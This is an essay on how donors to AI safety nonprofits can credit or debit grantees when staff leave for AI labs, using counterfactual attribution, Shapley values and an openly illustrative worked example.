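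A trainee's departure is different because every MATS fellow leaves after twelve weeks, or within about another year if the programme extends the fellowship. For summer 2026, MATS offered each fellow a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 of computing power, plus housing and mentoring. It spends that money whether the fellow then goes to Anthropic, METR or a bank. The departure doesn't stop a project or leave a junior without a supervisor. The donor's money may still have been misspent if the fellow would have reached the same job without help, or if a rejected applicant would have done more with the place.

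The real cases fall between these two. METR may have lost less than Kwa's record there suggests, since he said he had been unproductive. Open Philanthropy could carry on much of Karnofsky's work through the leaders he had trained. Redwood was probably less able to cover for its chief scientist, Greenblatt, when he went to METR.

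## How donors should credit a grantee whose staff join a lab

When METR or Redwood applies for its next grant, a donor must decide how to credit it for staff who have left for labs since the last one. Funders and career organisations have tried to measure this kind of influence for more than a decade, mostly by asking people what led them to their jobs. The answers help explain how someone came to work on AI safety. To judge a move into a lab, a donor also needs to know who would otherwise have filled the post and what the nonprofit lost.

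### How funders have counted influence carried by people

In late 2020, Open Philanthropy surveyed 217 people, most of whom worked on risks to humanity's long-term future or were interested in doing so. Rose explains in *Introduction & Takeaways* that Open Philanthropy mostly invited people whom it or its advisers expected to do unusually valuable work. It wanted to learn which programmes had helped them so that it could make better grants.

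Respondents listed anything that had raised the good they expected to do above the "default outcome" for people with similar abilities and backgrounds, then chose the four most important items. Open Philanthropy divided the number of times respondents chose each organisation by the total number of choices (867).

Later in the survey, respondents saw a list of 34 organisations, written works and discussion groups, and answered the question "How did this influence affect you?" for each. An influence earned 1 point if it had helped slightly, 3 if it had helped and 10 if it had helped a lot, and lost the same amounts if it had been a hindrance. Open Philanthropy also gave each respondent a weight, which was its own rough guess at the value of that person's career. An influence's score was

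Σ (weight × points for that influence) ÷ Σ (weight × points for all influences).

The results depended heavily on how Open Philanthropy asked about influences. It ranked first or second when respondents saw its name on a list, but 13th or 15th when they had to name influences unprompted. In a sample of 50 respondents, about a fifth contradicted themselves by preferring something on the list to an item they had earlier put in their top four.

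The weights cause a different problem. OpenAI scored much better with the weights than without them, because its employees tended to have high weights and to credit their employer. A funder that already thinks lab jobs are valuable will give lab staff high weights, and whatever led them to the lab will then score well. So the funder can't use the weighted scores to judge whether those jobs are valuable.

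*The case for AI safety capacity building work* reports that when Coefficient Giving repeated the survey in 2023, 25% of respondents put a university group among their top four influences. Only 3% named Redwood and 2% named MATS, though the answers mostly reflect 2020 to 2022, when MATS was new. People seem to have been describing what drew them into the field, so a donor who wants to know how much of a researcher's skill came from Redwood would need to ask a different question.

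80,000 Hours tried to score each career it had changed. In the system described by 80,000 Hours (2019), a change earned 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 points, or a negative score if the advice had done harm. The score depended on how likely the person was to make the change anyway and how much more good they would do as a result. Roughly, it was proportional to

(1 − chance of the change happening anyway) × (value of the new career − value of the old one).

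The first factor could remove 80% or more of the value, or 20% or less, so judging it differently could change the result fourfold. Under this system, 80,000 Hours had recorded more than 2,100 positive changes and only five negative ones by the end of 2018.

After that review, Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, asked some of the people behind the top-rated changes more detailed questions about what they would have done otherwise. Some gave 80,000 Hours a much smaller role than it had claimed. According to 80,000 Hours' *Our mistakes*, Cotra estimated that it had overstated its effect on the careers it tracked by a factor of two, and five changes rated 100 or more failed its new standard. 80,000 Hours also hadn't properly subtracted what people would have learned in the meantime when it took credit for getting them into jobs sooner.

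80,000 Hours replaced the points with detailed studies of the most important cases and simpler criteria for the rest. Todd (2021), in *80,000 Hours Annual Review*, reported 188 changes that met the simpler criteria and a net gain of 11 "top plan changes", after removing one that no longer qualified. More recently, 80,000 Hours reported that it had carried out 491 searches for employers since 2023 and knew of 24 placements in which a search made some difference, about one for every 20 searches. It also knew of 142 people who took up opportunities in 2024 that they found on its job board, but that figure doesn't exclude people who would have found them elsewhere.

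The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, commissioned a more elaborate model to compare programmes that bring people into the field. Its unit is the quality-adjusted research year. One unit is 2,000 hours of work by a research scientist of average ability for machine learning, working now and at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (making models hard to fool with hostile inputs). For anyone else, the model multiplies

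time spent on research × type of researcher × ability × relevance of the topic × productivity × discount for later work × chance of still working in AI.

It adds this up over the careers of everyone in a programme, then subtracts what the same people would have produced without it.

The model multiplies its factors together, so errors in them multiply too. In the model, a $5,200 social event at a machine learning conference yields 150 research years, at about $35 each, and a $9 million fellowship for younger students yields 43, at about $209,000 each. The Center for AI Safety warns against taking such numbers out of context. They depend on the assumption that research loses 20% of its value with each year of delay, which makes one year of research today worth about six years of research done eight years from now. If research instead became 20% more valuable each year, one year of research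 today would be worth less than a quarter of a year done eight years from now. The model also gives no value to the work of politicians or lobbyists, and it would presumably give little to Karnofsky's work on Anthropic's safety policy.

All three methods compare a person's career with the one that person would otherwise have had. None of them subtracts the work the next-best hire would have done, which a donor needs to do when judging a move into a lab.

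### Credit for the grant and the value of the move

A donor may want to know whether the money spent on developing a researcher did any good through the lab that hired her. The answer is

credit for the grant = attribution share × (mover's value at the lab − next-best hire's value) × years.

Or the donor may want to know whether the world is better off because she left the nonprofit. That requires a different calculation:

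value of the move = gain at the lab − loss at the nonprofit.

The gain at the lab is the mover's advantage over the next-best hire, multiplied by the years that advantage lasts. The second formula has no attribution share because who trained her doesn't affect where she is more useful.

The share is easiest to estimate as a probability. A share of one half means that, without the nonprofit, there would have been an even chance that she would never have been in a position to take the job and the lab would have hired the runner-up. If she would certainly have got there a year later anyway, the nonprofit should claim credit for only that year, minus the value of whatever she would have learned in the meantime.

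### An illustrative case

Hanna Reyes, the invented evaluator who took her test of AI agents into a lab, can serve as an example. All the figures are illustrative, and the unit is one year of her work at the nonprofit, so her work there is worth 1.0 a year. Her work at the lab is worth 2.0 a year because the models she works on reach far more people. The runner-up for the lab job would have done four-fifths of it just as well but would never have introduced the test, so the runner-up's work would have been worth 1.6 a year. Reyes stays at the lab for three years, and the nonprofit's attribution share is one half.

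The credit for the grant is 0.5 × (2.0 − 1.6) × 3 = 0.6 research-years. A nonprofit that claimed full credit for the post would report 2.0 × 3 = 6.0, ten times as much. Ignoring the runner-up makes the claim five times too large, and ignoring everyone else who helped Reyes doubles it.

The nonprofit takes six months to replace her, so it loses 0.5 years of her work. Her successor is worth 0.7 a year, so over the remaining two and a half years it loses another 2.5 × 0.3 = 0.75. The total loss is 1.25 years of her work, well within the range that Jäger and colleagues inferred for small German firms. The lab gains 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, so the value of the move is 1.2 − 1.25 = −0.05. That difference is too small for anyone to estimate, so the move is about neutral.

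A grant can earn credit from a move that did no good overall because the two results compare what happened with different alternatives. The credit of 0.6 is relative to a world in which the nonprofit had never employed Reyes, while the −0.05 is relative to one in which she had stayed. A donor can reasonably be glad to have paid for her early career and indifferent to her departure.

A donor who also measures the nonprofit's own work must avoid counting the loss twice. If the nonprofit's output falls after Reyes leaves, its results over the next three years will already include the loss of 1.25, so the donor should add the 0.6 to those results and subtract nothing more.

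Neither calculation includes damage to outside scrutiny. While Reyes was interviewing at the lab, the nonprofit published a milder verdict on one of the lab's safeguards than she had first drafted. If that allowed the lab to delay a repair, donors should add the resulting harm to the nonprofit's loss. This case is so close to neutral that even a small harm would decide the result.

### Changing the assumptions

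The lab's gain depends on how much better Reyes is than the runner-up, so even a very able researcher may add little by moving. The table below, also illustrative, changes one assumption at a time and gives all values in research-years over the same three years.

| Case | Gain at the lab | Credit for the grant | Loss at the nonprofit | Value of the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original assumptions | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.25 | −0.05 |
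| The post would have stayed empty | 6.0 | 3.0 | 1.25 | +4.75 |
| The runner-up is as good as Reyes | 0 | 0 | 1.25 | −1.25 |
| The lab dismisses Reyes after one year | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.25 | −0.85 |
| The work at the lab does harm | −0.6 | −0.3 | 1.25 | −1.85 |

A grantee has an incentive to claim that the post would have stayed empty, since this multiplies its credit by five. The donor should ask for evidence, such as how long the lab advertised the post or whether it created the post for this person. The claim is more plausible for a senior specialist than for a junior researcher, because the hiring managers MATS interviewed had plenty of good junior candidates.

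If the lab's second choice would have done the job just as well, hiring the nonprofit's employee brought no benefit to offset the nonprofit's loss. Her career may still look like a success, because she has an important job and does it well.

The dismissal case assumes that the lab replaces Reyes with someone like the runner-up, and that she does no comparable work in the other two years. If she went straight back to her old post, the nonprofit's loss would be only 0.65 and the move would come out at −0.25. If the lab abolished her post instead of refilling it, the result would be much worse, because the runner-up might have kept the job and contributed 1.6 research-years of safety work a year for two more years. The lab would then lose 3.2 research-years. OpenAI's dismissals in October 2026 give donors a reason to consider this possibility before they credit anyone with a long career at a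 lab.

In the last case, Reyes's work does 1.0 of harm a year, perhaps by making a dangerous model easier to sell, and the less capable runner-up would have done 0.8, so her greater skill makes things worse. If the runner-up would instead have done 1.5 of harm a year, her presence would prevent 1.5 of harm over three years, and the move would be worth +0.25 even though her work is still harmful. A commenter argued much the same to Remmelt Ellen, saying that the lab would otherwise hire someone less concerned about safety. This can be true, but any grantee could offer it as an excuse, so a donor should want to know something about who the lab would actually have hired instead.

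Small errors in estimating the runner-up's value can also change the sign of the result. The move is worth +0.55 if the runner-up is worth 1.4 a year instead of 1.6, and −0.65 if the runner-up is worth 1.8. A donor who can't tell those two candidates apart doesn't know whether the move did good, and should write down a range that includes both results. The Center for AI Safety's 20% discount lowers the original estimate slightly, to about −0.1, because the vacancy comes at the start while the lab's gain is spread over three years.

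### When several organisations helped the same person

Marius Hobbhahn says Apollo Research wouldn't exist without MATS. He told Coefficient Giving's grantmaker that he had also benefited from the people who first persuaded him to take AI risk seriously, the funder whose personal grants removed his financial excuses, his mentor Evan Hubinger, and the donors who provided Apollo's starting capital. Several of these may have been necessary for Apollo to exist, and if each claimed full credit for that reason, donors would count Apollo several times over.

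A donor who credits only a person's last employer before a lab can miss important earlier help. Gabriel Wu, who works on alignment at OpenAI, had been through a student group at Harvard and an interpretability bootcamp, and had worked with the Alignment Research Center. When asked what mattered most, he began with the students who had believed in him and pushed him to apply for things.

80,000 Hours' 2018 review describes how it helped Cullen, a law student who planned to join OpenAI to work on AI policy. An adviser suggested the field and made introductions, which led to an internship and a job offer at a research centre in Oxford. Both Cullen and 80,000 Hours thought this career would have been quite unlikely without the advice. Even so, 80,000 Hours held itself only partly responsible for such changes, because other people's efforts were also necessary.

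Suppose Reyes had attended a training programme before she joined the nonprofit. Her chance of reaching the lab job would have been 20% with neither, 50% with the programme alone and 40% with the nonprofit alone. She had both and got the job, so we count that chance as 100%. Without the nonprofit her chance falls by 50 percentage points, and without the programme it falls by 60. If each organisation claims its full effect on the lab's gain of 1.2, the nonprofit claims 0.6 and the programme 0.72. The total, 1.32, is more than the lab gained.

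The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, avoids this by averaging what each contributor adds over every order in which they could have arrived. The nonprofit raises Reyes's chance from 20% to 40% if it comes first and from 50% to 100% if it comes second, an average of 35 points. The programme adds 30 points if it comes first and 60 if it comes second, an average of 45. So the nonprofit gets credit for 0.42 research-years and the programme for 0.54. Neither gets the remaining 0.24, because Reyes might have reached the job without them.

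A donor deciding whether the nonprofit was worth funding should use 0.6, the amount that would have been lost without it. When adding up the achievements of everyone it funds, the donor should instead use 0.42 and 0.54, so that the total doesn't exceed what was achieved.

This is too much work for most careers. A donor would have to estimate four chances for two organisations and 32 for five, nearly all of them for situations that never happened. When a respondent named two influences together, Open Philanthropy split the credit by judgement, most often half and half. For example, when someone credited coaching from 80,000 Hours, it gave half to the organisation and half to the individual coach. A donor can do the same, as long as the shares for one person add up to no more than one.

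The survey is also a reason to leave much of the credit unassigned. About 62% of the choices in the open question didn't name a particular organisation, person, work or group, and some were as general as a supportive family. Organisations received about 40% of the rest, or roughly 15% of all choices. By that standard, giving a single employer half the credit is generous. But respondents were explaining how they came to do good in general, and an employer may matter more to the particular skill that made a lab choose one candidate over another.

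### A former employee compared with an agreement

A nonprofit can also influence a lab through an agreement, such as one that lets its staff test each new model before release. The donor should ask the same question about the next-best alternative. If METR hadn't signed the agreement, Apollo Research might have, and in that case METR should claim credit only for the difference between its tests and Apollo's. But under an agreement the nonprofit usually keeps the person who does the work, so the donor has less to subtract from the nonprofit's credit.

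An agreement can outlast the people who negotiated it, although some last only as long as the lab finds them convenient. An employee's influence may end when they leave. If one in ten such employees left each year, a donor should expect about 2.6 years of work within a three-year period instead of three, which would reduce the lab's gain from Reyes to about 1.0. But part of her influence could outlast her job, because once the lab routinely runs her test on every new model, it may keep doing so after she leaves. For that part, the donor should count the years until the lab drops the test or would have adopted something similar anyway.

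Donors can also check an agreement more easily than an employee's influence. They can ask to read it, or at least find out how many models the nonprofit tested and whether it could publish the results. An employee's most important contribution may be talking a manager out of a bad decision in a meeting that outsiders never hear about. That makes it equally hard for a donor to confirm real influence and to disprove an exaggerated claim. A fair approach is to give provisional credit for influence nobody can check and record it separately from influence that has left public evidence.

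The nonprofit also has more control over an agreement than over a former employee. Under an agreement, it chooses which evaluators to send and what to test, and it can withdraw if the lab breaks the terms. It can't give instructions to a former employee, who owes loyalty to the lab and may come to disagree with their old colleagues. The lab has some control in both cases, since it can refuse to renew the agreement or dismiss the employee.

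An employee can do some things an agreement can't, such as writing the code for a safeguard or noticing a problem before anyone has thought to test for it. When a former employee helps the nonprofit get access, the donor should count the benefit once, as part of either the move or the agreement.

### Questions to ask a grantee

For a senior departure, a donor could reasonably ask the nonprofit:

- Whom would the lab have hired instead, and how do you know?
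- What has the lab done that it would not have done with that person in the post? Who outside your organisation can confirm it?
- What did the person learn from you that they could not have got from your publications or from another employer?
- Which other employers, programmes and funders are likely to claim credit for this person?
- How long was the post empty, and which projects did you delay or drop?
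- When did the person start talking to the lab about a job, and what work about that lab did they do afterwards?
- Is the person still there, and still doing the work you described?
- Who turned down an offer from a lab in the same period, and what have they done since?

The last question matters because a list of people who left includes no one to compare them with. If staff who stayed at the nonprofit have done more good than those who left, the work of those who stayed is a better result to report than the placements.

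A donor making a large grant should speak to the person who moved as well as the nonprofit, because 80,000 Hours found that its top cases looked weaker once an outsider asked detailed questions. The difference between Open Philanthropy's rankings suggests starting with an open question, such as what prepared the person for the job, before mentioning the grantee. A lab employee may be unable to describe confidential work, but can usually say whether the runner-up for the job would have done the same work.

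Vague answers about what would have happened otherwise are hard to use. One MATS alumnus credited the programme with two conferences and chose three answers about its effect: that probably no version would have happened otherwise, that MATS had brought them forward by less than six months, and that it had brought them forward by more than six months. A donor can avoid this by asking for the percentage chance that the outcome would have happened anyway and, if it would have, when. MATS also asked whether it had made any outcome worse, which is worth copying. One engineer replied that they would probably have improved more by staying in their previous job.

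Donors should ask about each move again a year or two later. In 2025 HIP, which helps professionals change careers, removed a few career transitions it had already counted because they never happened. A researcher who does join a lab to work on safety may have switched to training its next model eighteen months later, and the nonprofit's report will still describe the original job unless somebody checks.

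This much effort makes sense only for a few people. For a training programme with hundreds of alumni, a donor would do better to investigate twenty alumni chosen at random than to read the twenty success stories the programme picks.

### What a count of moves would reward

If donors paid for placements, a nonprofit could raise its score without influencing any lab. It could recruit people whom labs already wanted and employ them for a year, though it would deserve almost no credit because the labs' next-best hires would have been almost as good. It could choose projects that look good in a job application over ones that labs find awkward. It would also have a reason to stay on good terms with the companies that hire its staff, which donors don't want in an evaluator. These incentives would make its reports less useful as its placements increased.

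80,000 Hours had trouble with a much more careful measure. In 2017 it set out to triple the points it counted for career changes in a year, while also concentrating on the more valuable changes. But the points didn't properly capture the value of those changes, which take one to three years to produce, and its planned projects were better suited to producing small ones. It dropped the target halfway through the year. Nobody had tried to cheat, but a nonprofit whose next grant depended on the number would be under more pressure to raise it.

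Penalizing grantees for departures would cause different problems. A nonprofit might avoid hiring the best candidates because a lab could poach them, press staff to stay when they could do far more good elsewhere, or keep people who are no longer productive. Managers would also have a reason to describe resignations vaguely, and donors would lose the information they need to judge the grant or the move.

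A donor can reduce both temptations by judging the nonprofit mainly on its own work and by asking where all its former staff went, including those who joined another nonprofit or left the field. The donor can also ask why they left, since three resignations in a year call for a different response if labs offered better jobs than if the director was impossible to work with.

Donors can also reduce the nonprofit's loss by funding a reserve for recruitment. In the illustrative case, the six-month vacancy accounted for 0.5 of the loss of 1.25. If a reserve had let the nonprofit fill the post on the day Reyes left, the loss would have been 3 × 0.3 = 0.9, and the move would have been worth +0.3. Donors should offer this money whether the departing employee is going to Anthropic, to METR or back to university, so that the nonprofit gains nothing by steering people towards any of them.
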